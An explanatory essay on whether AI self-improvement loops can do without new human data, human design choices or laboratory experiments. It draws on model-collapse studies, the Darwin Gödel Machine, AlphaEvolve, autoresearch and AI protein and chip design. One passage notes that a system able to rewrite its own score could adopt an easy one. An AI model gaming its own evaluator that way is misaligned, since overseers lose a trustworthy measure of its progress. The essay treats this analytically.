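A self-training loop can make models worse, not just stop improving them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement set of articles, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. The text deteriorated with each generation. By the ninth, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

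Rare things disappear first because a sample can miss them. If a fact appears in one sentence out of 10,000, a sample of 10,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained on that sample is unlikely to produce the fact, so the next model's training data is even less likely to include it. One model's errors also become training data for the next.

The experiment had each generation's output replace nearly everything that came before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this is unrealistic, because nobody has to throw the original data away. The difference is easy to see for a model that estimates a single average. Suppose each generation sees n observations with variance σ², and then generates n more around its own estimate. If the new observations replace the old, every generation adds a fresh error, and after t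 generations the variance of the estimate is

tσ²/n,

which grows without limit. If the new observations join the old ones, batch number t makes up only 1/t of the pool and its error counts for correspondingly less. The variance is then

(σ²/n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds about 1.65σ²/n, however long the process runs. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound with the same factor for linear regression, and found that accumulating data also prevented collapse in small language models and in generators of images and molecules. Shumailov and colleagues' own results point the same way: when they kept a tenth of the original text in every generation, the damage was much smaller.

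This reply seems convincing against the claim that synthetic data must ruin a model. Keeping old human text is enough to limit the error, so the argument doesn't require new human text. But limiting the error doesn't make a model improve. The average in the example never becomes more accurate than it was after the first generation. The self-play systems improve only because they use Python, Lean, a vote or a Judge to favour some outputs over others.

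### Does training add ability?

When a score rises, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be giving right answers more often on problems the base model already solved occasionally. In the second case, the loop relies on a limited set of abilities that came from human text, so the gains should eventually stop.

Researchers try to tell these apart by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. When a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

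pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the base model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once. If training raises its success rate per attempt to 50%, the usual one-attempt score rises by 49 points, but the 256-attempt score can rise by only eight. Training has made the model far more reliable on a problem it could already solve given enough attempts.

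*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes an influential earlier study of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Training often raised one-attempt scores, but with many attempts the trained models solved no more problems than the base models, and sometimes fewer. This is to be expected because reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, and a problem on which every attempt fails offers nothing to strengthen. The 2026 paper argues that training can get past the base model's limit if some outside structure, such as a well-ordered series of problems, first brings harder problems within the model's reach.

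Other results suggest that it can. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it solved some that the base model had failed at every attempt. Ordinary reinforcement learning never solved 1,346 of the 3,323 theorems in four million generated outputs. The Solver in Bailey and colleagues' self-play system, which trained on self-made practice theorems, proved almost 10% of those 1,346 after eight million. The comparison is uneven because the self-play system generated twice as many outputs, but it made steady progress on these theorems from the start.

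The headline comparison is weaker evidence. The seven-billion-parameter model eventually solved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family, but by then the self-play run had used about 1,900 outputs per theorem, while the larger model had four attempts at each.

Lucky guesses can distort this test. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that several of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get about 23% of them within 256 attempts. Lean proofs avoid this problem because the model must write a whole proof rather than a number. The result also depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. If a base model would need a billion attempts to find a proof, a version that finds it in ten has gained something new for practical purposes, even if the base model could have found the proof in principle.

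Short training runs on problems the model can already sometimes solve probably draw on existing ability, while long runs with strict checkers and well-chosen intermediate problems can add new ability. It is unclear whether the Absolute Zero Reasoner and R-Zero gained new ability, because their main results are only success rates per attempt.

### What laboratories still buy

In 2025, AI companies were paying people a great deal for training tasks, which they would have little reason to do if models could supply all their own. TechCrunch (2025), in *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*, reported that Surge, which sells human-made training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, had taken in about $1.2 billion in 2024. It also cited a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on environments, which are simulated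 workplaces where a model practises tasks and has its results graded.

The shift towards environments resembles the change from demonstrations to checkers in the research systems. An expert who writes a grader instead of a worked solution supplies a signal that a model can use on millions of attempts, rather than a single example. This sharply reduces the human input per training example, but the loop may still need the grader.

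Spending on data is an unreliable measure of that dependence. A company may keep buying data that adds little, because its rivals do or because the price is small next to the cost of chips. Its spending could also fall while it collects more information from people. For example, a coding assistant that records which suggestions programmers accept collects expert judgements every day without the company paying for them as training data.

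### Signals of independence from new data

None of these experiments covers more than one generation. The improved model never goes on to write the pretraining data for its successor, so even a perfect result would leave open what happens when a laboratory freezes its data and trains several models in turn. Within a single generation, the following would count as evidence that a loop no longer needs new human data:

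| Signal | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Scores keep rising over many rounds without new human problems | People may use benchmarks to decide when to stop, and an average can hide a failure. In one of Pu and colleagues' runs, accuracy on the practised task fell to 0.4% while the average over several tests stayed above its starting point. |
| Outside checkers find the loop's own labels as accurate late in the run as early | The labels may be correct but the problems repetitive. |
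| The loop keeps producing new problems at a useful level of difficulty | The problems may have nothing to do with what people want solved, as when Bailey and colleagues hid the target theorems. |
| With many attempts, the trained model solves problems that the base model never does | Lucky guesses count as solutions, and more attempts might have let the base model succeed. |
| Adding fresh human problems to a matched run brings no further gain | The added problems may be too easy or too similar to old ones, and a short run may end before the loop exhausts its stock. |
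| Laboratories buy less human-made data while progress continues | Customers' usage data, stronger models' outputs and graders bought earlier may have taken its place. |

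## Coding agents that rewrite their own programs

AlphaGo Zero and the self-taught language models improved their play or their answers, but they did not change the human-written program that ran their training. Some newer systems edit programs, in some cases their own. These systems are relevant to whether self-improvement still depends on a different outside input, human design ideas, because a system that could think up its next improvement, build it and check that it works might not need any more ideas from people.

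### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A coding agent is a language model combined with ordinary software, often called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and controls what happens after each step. A better scaffold can make the same model much better at programming. Because the scaffold is a program, a coding agent can try to improve its own scaffold.

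*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the idea of a program that rewrites itself to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. A coding agent can't produce such proofs, because a new testing tool, for example, might help one model and hinder another. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the change without a proof, then measures how well the new agent does on a coding benchmark.

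The run starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
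5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

An agent with a low score stays in the archive but is less likely to be chosen as a parent. This was useful because the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their own parents.

After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On all of Polyglot it rose less, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick the best of many agents on a small test, because the top score usually reflects luck as well as ability.

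No person suggested features during the run. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace text without rewriting the whole file, and to try a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. These ideas are sensible but ordinary, and the underlying model had learned from a great deal of human-written code. The agent probably drew on a fixed stock of human ideas more than it invented new ones.

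That underlying model never changed. Zhang and colleagues left retraining it for later work because of the cost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote all the modifications, and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent gave a Polyglot score of 32.0%, slightly better than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved with o3-mini. Using the improved scaffold as well added only 1.3 points. The scaffold mattered far more on SWE-bench, where the starting agent scored 19.0% and the evolved one 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

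### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Zhang and colleagues ran two main ablations, one without self-modification and one without the archive. They also ran a milder variant that kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
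| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Removing self-modification tests whether a better coding agent is also better at improving coding agents. The system still produces, tests and stores new agents, but the original agent writes all the changes. This version improved by 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and by 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24. So repeatedly proposing and testing changes with an unchanging agent accounted for about three-fifths of the improvement. The remaining ten or so points on each benchmark are the evidence that the agents also got better at improving agents.

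The ten-point gap is probably not due to chance. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, although the reduced version might vary more. Zhang and colleagues also found that the reduced version's gains tapered off quickly, so the gap might have widened in a longer run.

Removing the archive tests the search procedure, which people designed and the agent could not edit. Without the archive, the system lost nearly all its improvement on SWE-bench and all of it on Polyglot. This is a harsh test, because a system that always builds on its latest version can't go back after a bad change. Always modifying the best agent so far recovered about 17 of the 27 points lost on SWE-bench, and the full system's wider choice of parent agents accounted for the other ten. Self-modification achieved very little without a good method for choosing which agent to modify,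 and people designed that method.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a similar search on any program whose quality a computer can score. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system prompts two Gemini models to edit the program, giving them a selection of earlier programs and their scores. It then runs each edited program and stores the result in a database, from which it draws the next selection.

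AlphaEvolve mostly improves other programs, but some of those programs train and run Google's AI models:

| Program | Reported saving | How Google checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average | Simulation on recent workloads not used in the search, then measurement across the live data centres |
| Matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which cuts total training time by 1% | Half of the real input sizes kept back for testing |
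| Attention code for a model that Google runs on a large scale | 32% faster, with a 15% speed-up in the surrounding steps | Random inputs, then a review by human experts |
| Arithmetic circuit in a future Google AI chip | Removes unnecessary bits | Review by the chip's designers |

The circuit result adds little, because Google's other design software found the same saving independently. The attention result speeds up running a trained model but not training one. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports nearly the same speedups as the paper but a smaller saving in engineering time. It compares days of automated experiments with "weeks" of expert effort, while the paper gives several months.

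The training figures also imply a limit. If making one piece of code 23% faster shortens training by 1%, that code must take up about a twentieth of the training time, so even reducing its running time to zero would save only about 5%. Further savings have to come from other parts of the program, and somebody has to write an evaluation function for each of them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The largest run tried about 2,500 designs without human help, but the search still depended on human judgement between runs. The researchers first had to build a test environment, do a small run, work out why the designs did worse on fresh data than on the score they had optimised, and run the search again.

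AlphaEvolve could in principle contribute to its own improvement. Novikov and colleagues found that it does better on matrix multiplication problems with its usual pair of Gemini models than with a small model alone. A stronger Gemini should therefore make AlphaEvolve stronger, and AlphaEvolve could then make training the next Gemini more efficient. They describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each cycle takes months.

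### Training experiments that run overnight

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released a small system called autoresearch. According to VentureBeat, he wanted agents to keep advancing research as fast as possible without human involvement. Karpathy gave an AI agent a program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text outside its training data. It keeps the change if the result is better, and otherwise reverses it and tries something else. According to Garry's List, the agent runs about 12 experiments an hour.

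Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 helpful changes. Together, these changes cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. This result is better evidence than the score inside the loop, because the agent had not tuned the larger model.

According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the 11% was a reduction from 2.02 to 1.80 hours in the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. In a January post quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy gave the time as 3.04 hours and credited many of the latest improvements to another open project, modded-nanogpt. So other changes had saved about an hour in the weeks before the agent's run, compared with the 13 minutes the agent saved. However, the agent started from a program that others had already optimised, which makes further savings harder to find.

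Some improvements from one session did not appear in the next. adlrocha reports that Karpathy called them "fragile". Judging hundreds of experiments on the same text also risks selecting changes that work only on that text.

Critics said that autoresearch merely repeated AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good settings and network designs. Karpathy replied that those methods were far weaker than his agent, which can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Both sides are partly right. By Karpathy's own account, the agent tends to adjust numerical settings unless he gives it specific instructions. When he told it to look for other people's ideas in modded-nanogpt, it also tried new network components, some of which helped, and the training time fell to 1.65 hours.

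*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) takes up the same dispute and concludes that agents do more than tune hyperparameters. Its evidence is 10,469 experiments that agents ran over 27 days on detecting collisions in dashcam video. If agents only adjusted numbers within a fixed network design, they would offer little that the older tools lack. Even if they do search among designs, people may have already published those designs.

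*AutoScientists* (2026) shows that an agent can stop finding improvements while some still remain. It replaces Karpathy's single agent with teams that run experiments in parallel on the network's design, its training schedule and the rule for adjusting its values. The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took the single agent 65. In another comparison, the teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The final scores differed by only about half a percent, but the single agent had stalled because of how it searched, and progress resumed only after humans designed the team system.

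### The choices people still make

The four systems divide the work between people and machines in similar ways:

| System | Goal | Score | Search procedure | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers chose better coding | Researchers chose existing benchmarks | Researchers fixed the archive and the rule for choosing parents; agents proposed the changes | Automatic rule |
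| AlphaEvolve | Engineers chose each program to improve | Engineers wrote the evaluation function | Researchers designed the evolutionary search; Gemini wrote the changes and some of its own instructions | Automatic inside the search; Google staff decided what to put into use |
| Autoresearch | Karpathy chose faster learning in a small model | Karpathy chose prediction error after five minutes | Karpathy wrote the loop and instructions; the agent chose the experiments | Automatic inside the loop; Karpathy tried the results on a larger model |
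| AutoScientists | Researchers adopted Karpathy's task | Researchers adopted Karpathy's score | Researchers designed the team system; agents chose the experiments | Automatic rule |

Sceptics see this as a fundamental limit. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that in evolutionary loops "the search space, fitness function, and mutation operators remain human-defined". The search space is the set of changes a system could make, the fitness function scores the system, and the mutation operators are its methods for generating changes. El Louadi concludes that such loops are closer to conventional optimisation than to the open-ended redesign Good had in mind.

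El Louadi's point about mutation operators no longer holds. Older evolutionary programs needed handwritten rules for altering code, and Novikov and colleagues replaced those rules with a language model that writes its own edits. The search space is also much wider. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its scaffold as any Python program, although it can't alter the language model inside. El Louadi is right that people choose the score, as they did in all four systems.

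The usual reply is that machines can take over these choices too. In AlphaEvolve, a language model already writes and refines some of the instructions that guide the search, and results got worse when Novikov and colleagues turned this off. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. Zhang and colleagues suggest also letting the tasks evolve along with the agent.

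This reply is convincing for the search procedure, because a fixed score can show whether a new procedure works better than the old one. It is weaker for the score, because a system that rewrites its own score needs some other standard to judge whether the new score is an improvement. If the system can rewrite that standard as well, it could adopt one that is easy to satisfy, so there has to be some standard that it cannot change to make success easier.

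But that something can be fixed, like the rules of Go. To show that a loop needs people to keep making choices, sceptics would have to find that progress stops when people no longer revise the score or redesign the search. The probe researchers' repeated repairs and the stalled single agent both suggest this, but these are small cases, and stronger agents might have made the same repairs themselves.

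### Better at a task or better at improving

A program can become much better at a task without becoming any better at making improvements. An agent that raises its coding score from 20% to 50% might find the next ten points easier because it is now a better programmer, or harder because it has used up the obvious ideas. The score is the same in either case, but improvement could reinforce itself only in the first.

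Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether this matters. Ord uses the term inclusively, even for loops in which people do nearly all the work or the gains soon fizzle out, and mentions Karpathy's experiment as a minor example of partly automated AI research. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, sets a stricter test, called recursive gain, which has two conditions. The current system must actually help to produce its successor, so that changing part of it would change how the successor comes about. The successor must then find further improvement easier. If wₜ(q) is the least work that system t needs to produce a system better than itself by an amount q, the usual form of this condition is

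wₜ₊₁(q) < wₜ(q).

A successor also passes if it can make a larger improvement than its predecessor could with the same work. Sunehag fixes how much outside information each system may receive, since a useful hint could save work without the system being any better. Recursive self-improvement requires recursive gains to continue from generation to generation, with the same evaluator and the same way of counting work.

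Suppose two loops both start with a system that scores 40 points, and each new generation scores ten points more than the last. The evaluator treats these ten-point gains as comparable, and people provide the same information each time.

| Generation | Score | Work in loop A | Work in loop B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000 machine-hours | 1,000 machine-hours |
| 2 | 60 | 800 machine-hours | 1,200 machine-hours |
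| 3 | 70 | 640 machine-hours | 1,440 machine-hours |

A benchmark chart would show the same progress for both, but only loop A has recursive gain. Suppose loop A always uses 100 machines, while loop B's owners start with 100 and double the number each generation. Loop A's first three generations take 10, 8 and 6.4 hours. Loop B's take 10, 6 and 3.6 hours, so it appears to be accelerating faster. If its owners then stop buying machines and the work per generation keeps growing at the same rate, loop B's fourth generation takes 4.3 hours, longer than its third. Loop A's fourth takes 5.1 hours, so loop A is still speeding up.

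Deciding which improvements are comparable is hard in practice. Raising a score from 40 to 50 points may take quite different skills from raising it from 60 to 70. The result can also depend on whose work is counted. Sunehag keeps human and machine work separate, because agents can reduce the hours researchers spend on each improvement while computation rises.

Autoresearch fails the first condition because its agent improves a different, much smaller model, which is never used to do the research. The 11% saving is useful, but it can't be evidence of recursive gain, however many experiments the agent runs.

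AlphaEvolve may show a little feedback. If everything else stays the same, a 1% cut in Gemini's training time makes the next model about 1% less work to train, and three such cuts in a row would save about 3%. That feedback would be real, but a slight increase in the difficulty of finding the next improvement would outweigh it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine gives the strongest evidence of the three. Its agents do produce their successors, and they improved more in 80 rounds than when the starting agent wrote all the changes. But some rounds may use more computing power than others, because an agent that tries every task several times uses more than one that tries once. Part of the advantage may therefore have come from extra computing power.

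The share of new agents that still work is a more direct sign of skill at making improvements. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote every change. However, the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, even though its agents did modify themselves. The full system's higher share therefore depends partly on which parents it chose, not just on how skilled they had become.

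A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, builds the distinction into its search. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) says the machine guides its search by "metaproductivity", which it calculates over a clade, meaning an agent and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can therefore be a good choice of parent if its descendants do well.

A cleaner test for recursive gain would give agents from rounds 0, 40 and 80 the same weak coding agent to improve, with the same language model and computing budget and no new hints from people. Because they would all work on the same agent, the difficulty of their own next step could not distort the comparison. If the later agents achieved a ten-point improvement with less computation, they would have become better at improving other agents. If they needed just as much, the rise from 20% to 50% would show that they had become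 better at programming but not at improving agents.

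## Protein and chip design: results that still need a laboratory or a factory

A coding agent can test a change to a program by running it, but a protein or computer chip design that looks good on a computer may fail once somebody makes it. A loop that designs proteins or chips may therefore depend on physical experiments even if it needs no new human data or ideas.

### General-purpose models that design proteins

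A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by attaching, or binding, to a protein involved in a disease, so biologists want new proteins that bind to a chosen target. In recent years they have designed these mostly with specialised AI models, which learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured.

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose models can do part of this work by reasoning and writing code. *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) describes the main experiment. Researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where each new protein should bind. The model wrote programs that produced shapes for the new proteins. SolubleMPNN, a specialised model, then supplied amino-acid sequences that should fold into those shapes, and other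 specialised models screened the candidates. *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (金融界, 2026) names Boltz-2 and ESMFold2 among the screening models.

OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of the designs and found signs of binding in 35, or 10.9%. Every target had at least one hit, but 18 of the 35 hits were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA.

In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote new sequences for small proteins already designed to bind. This worked for 75 of 88 designs on one target but only 8 of 59 on another.

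### How laboratories test binding

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes in detail the laboratory work in a similar project at Anthropic. Two companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and tested them by surface plasmon resonance, which detects molecules sticking to a surface by measuring changes in how the surface reflects light. Adaptyv Bio fixed each design to a sensor and washed the target over it at five concentrations, from 10 to 1,000 nanomolar (nM). If a design binds, the signal curves upwards as target molecules attach, rises further at higher concentrations, and usually falls when the flow of target stops.

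Biologists describe the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, K_D, the concentration of target at which half the copies of the design have a target molecule attached. In the simplest case, the share occupied at concentration C is

C / (C + K_D).

A "hit" is a design that binds its target strongly enough for a particular test to detect. Claude's best design against a protein called RBX1 had a K_D of 3.9 nM, so 72% of the design's copies would be bound at a target concentration of 10 nM. The winning entry in an earlier open competition had a K_D of 45 nM on the same test plate, so 18% of its copies would be bound at that concentration. A very weak binder with a K_D of 100,000 nM would reach only 1% even at the highest concentration tested, and the laboratory would probably record a failure.

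Laboratory tests are a less reliable check than the rules of Go. Adaptyv Bio could not produce 61 of the designs. One target clumped during testing, which made the results for all 120 designs for it unusable. The two companies' initial readings agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Neither company knew which AI model had produced a design or how highly the model had ranked it, a precaution to keep expectations from affecting the readings.

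### What the hit rates show

The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments automated different parts of the work:

| | GPT-6.2 | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of binding site | Researchers | Claude |
| Shape of the new protein | GPT-6.2 | Specialised models that Claude ran |
| Amino-acid sequence | SolubleMPNN | Mostly SolubleMPNN |
| Choice of designs to test | Specialised models helped to screen them | Claude, mainly using specialised models' scores |
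| Verifier | Onava | Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience |
| Designs that bound | 35 of 322 (10.9%) | 354 of 1,320 (26.8%) |

Claude worked for 24 to 48 hours at a time without human input into the designs. But people chose the targets, wrote a 16,000-word guide to running such a project, and paid for up to $50,000 of computing per session.

These hit rates don't show which model is better at design, because the targets, laboratories and counting rules differ. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) has the same problem when it compares GPT-6.2's 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model.

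A hit rate of 10.9% is impressive for prediction, even though about nine in ten of the selected designs failed. According to Shanehsazzadeh, early projects had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find binders. If each design had an independent 10.9% chance of binding, testing 26 would give a 95% chance of at least one hit, so computation has already replaced a great deal of laboratory work.

But the chances aren't independent, because some targets are much harder than others. Claude's designs bound TREM2 in 72 of 90 cases and a bacterial protein, MBP, in none of 90. The computer scores did little to predict this, so the failures became clear only in laboratory tests. On a scale where higher means more confident, the median scores for the three least successful targets were 0.68 to 0.70, compared with 0.72 for two of the successful ones.

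A model's rising score on a computer benchmark is even weaker evidence. On MotifBench, a computer-based test of protein design, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's, but nobody has yet confirmed that advantage in a laboratory. Larger versions of an earlier OpenAI protein model, GPT-4b micro, did predictably better on protein benchmarks, but the company called such computer tests "often of limited value" because it was unclear whether better scores meant more useful proteins. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) adds that some benchmark results for the GPT-6 models may reflect memorised answers.

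Binding is also just the first step towards a drug. The protein must avoid binding to other molecules, remain stable, have the intended biological effect and be safe. Data on several of these properties are too scarce and inconsistent for reliable prediction.

Even the computer screening relied on past experiments. Anthropic chose its scoring method by testing several on 3,532 earlier designs, of which laboratories had confirmed 391 as binders. Neither project shows whether a continuing supply of experimental results is necessary, because Claude's sessions ended before the laboratory work began and OpenAI's two experiments used different tasks.

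### Why mathematics can do without experiments

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem is true by checking its proof, so a self-improvement loop in mathematics can run through millions of attempts without anyone having to build or measure anything.

Physics determines whether two proteins bind, so binding may be computable in principle, but an exact calculation for thousands of atoms surrounded by water requires far too much computing power. Researchers use approximations instead, and they need experiments to find out where these fail. Better approximations would reduce the number of experiments, perhaps to almost none for familiar kinds of protein, though unfamiliar kinds might still need many.

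A proof also can't establish that its assumptions describe the world. Suppose an AI system proves that a molecule will bind if its energy follows a certain formula. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the formula, but someone has to measure real molecules to find out whether the formula is right. Success in mathematics is therefore poor evidence that an AI system can predict how molecules behave, though it is good evidence that the system can answer questions that axioms settle.

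AI research is closer to mathematics in this respect. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test which changes to AI systems speed up their own progress, although these tests use research compute. A loop could therefore become much better at designing AI without learning anything new about untested molecules. Chan and colleagues also note that even AI systems far more capable than people might not greatly speed up technology in general, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time.

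### Three feedback loops in computing

Computer chips matter more directly to AI progress than proteins do, because AI systems run on them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three ways in which better AI could lead to better AI:

| Loop | What AI improves | What has to happen physically |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Existing chips run the experiments and training |
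| Chip technology | The performance of each chip | A factory makes the new design, and engineers measure it |
| Chip production | The number of chips | People or robots build factories, equipment and power supplies |

The software loop needs no new hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this loop by assuming a constant amount of hardware. It responds to sceptics who expect slow hardware development and production to prevent runaway progress. If software improvements alone can drive the acceleration, delays in chip factories would not stop it.

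The other two loops, chip technology and chip production, depend on the physical world in different ways. Chip technology needs information from experiments. Engineers can prove with a computer that a circuit multiplies numbers correctly, but they have to make the chip to learn exactly how fast it runs, how hot it gets and how many copies have defects. Chip production mainly needs machines, materials and electricity, because making another million copies of a proven chip requires little new knowledge.

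Chan and colleagues note that better chips have long powered better design tools, a feedback loop older than modern AI. But faster design has a limited effect if the physical steps take most of the time. Suppose a new generation of chips takes 36 months, with 12 for design and 24 for making prototypes, measuring them and preparing production. An AI system that designed a perfect chip instantly would cut the total to 24 months, making the cycle 1.5 times as fast. To shorten the cycle further, it would have to speed up the physical steps or eliminate some of them.

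### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system for chip design, arranges the parts of a chip. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to place a chip's large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time. The network's reward was a quick estimate of how long and how crowded the wiring would be. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts. Google used the method in several generations of the TPUs that train its AI models, so AlphaChip is part of a chip-technology loop, in which AI helps design the chips used to train AI. People still designed the circuits and chose the reward, and factories still made the chips.

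*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested the version of the code that Google had released and found that a commercial design tool and an older search method, simulated annealing, generally did better. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, attached a warning that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims. It later removed the warning and published an addendum by the original team.

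Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the critics had not pre-trained AlphaChip on earlier chips, had used far less computing power, had stopped training too early and had tested outdated kinds of chip. These are serious differences, although Google did not release a pre-trained version until 2024. Because the critics' rerun changed several inputs at once, we can't tell from its poor result which of them AlphaChip depends on.

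Google's use of the layouts shows that they work in manufactured chips, but not that they beat the alternatives. The published comparisons on both sides rely on estimates from design software. A physical test would require manufacturing two chips that differ only in layout and measuring both, which is too expensive just to resolve an academic dispute.

### Predictions registered before the test

One sign of how little a system depends on experiments is how often its predictions, made before any test, turn out right. Anthropic's study comes close to measuring this. Claude ranked its 30 designs for each target, and nobody changed the order afterwards. Across 41 rankings, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. Claude could therefore partly tell which designs would work, but no better than the specialised models' scores, which it had largely used to rank them.

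If a loop no longer needs a laboratory to check its designs, its predictions should match a laboratory's results about as often as a second laboratory's results would. In Anthropic's study, two laboratories agreed 89% of the time. But simple agreement is misleading because only 27% of the designs bound, so a system that always predicted failure would have been right 73% of the time. The score should therefore show accuracy separately for designs that bound and designs that didn't. Somebody other than the system's developers should choose the target proteins, since developers could raise the success rate by avoiding hard ones like MBP.

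### Laboratory rounds per confirmed result

A second signal is the number of laboratory rounds needed for each confirmed result. A round means designing something, making it, measuring it and learning from the measurements. Claude found binders for 14 of 15 targets in one round. If successive AI systems need fewer rounds on equally hard targets, experiments are becoming less important.

The size of each round also matters, because a loop that requires one enormous round may depend on the laboratory more than one that requires three small ones. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes screening more than a million candidates against 133 targets, with hit rates of up to 63.5%. Claude's designs required testing 3.7 proteins per binder overall. On 13 targets, one Claude model reduced this number from 3.8 to 2.7 when it worked on one target at a time with 2.8 times the computing budget per target.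 Either the extra computing or the narrower focus could explain the improvement.

The count also has to include failed rounds, and the standard for a confirmed result has to match the loop's purpose. If the aim is a drug that kills cancer cells, counting every protein that binds its target as a confirmed result would make the loop look far less dependent on experiments than it is.

### Hiding the last round's results

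The most direct signal is how much worse the next round goes if the designers don't see the last round's results. Suppose two protein-design programmes, A and B, each upgrade their AI model after round one and then split into two groups with equal computing power. In each programme, only one group sees the round-one results. The laboratory tests designs from both groups, so the comparison measures how much the programme needs results to learn from, not how much it needs a laboratory to check its designs.

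| Invented hit rates | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Round one | 10% | 10% |
| Round two, with round-one results | 25% | 25% |
| Round two, without round-one results | 22% | 12% |
| Share of the improvement lost | 20% | 87% |

The share lost is

(H_with − H_without) / (H_with − H₁),

where H₁ is the hit rate in round one and the other two are the hit rates in round two. In their ordinary work the two programmes would look identical, since both rise from 10% to 25%. But most of A's improvement comes from its better model, while nearly all of B's comes from the laboratory results.

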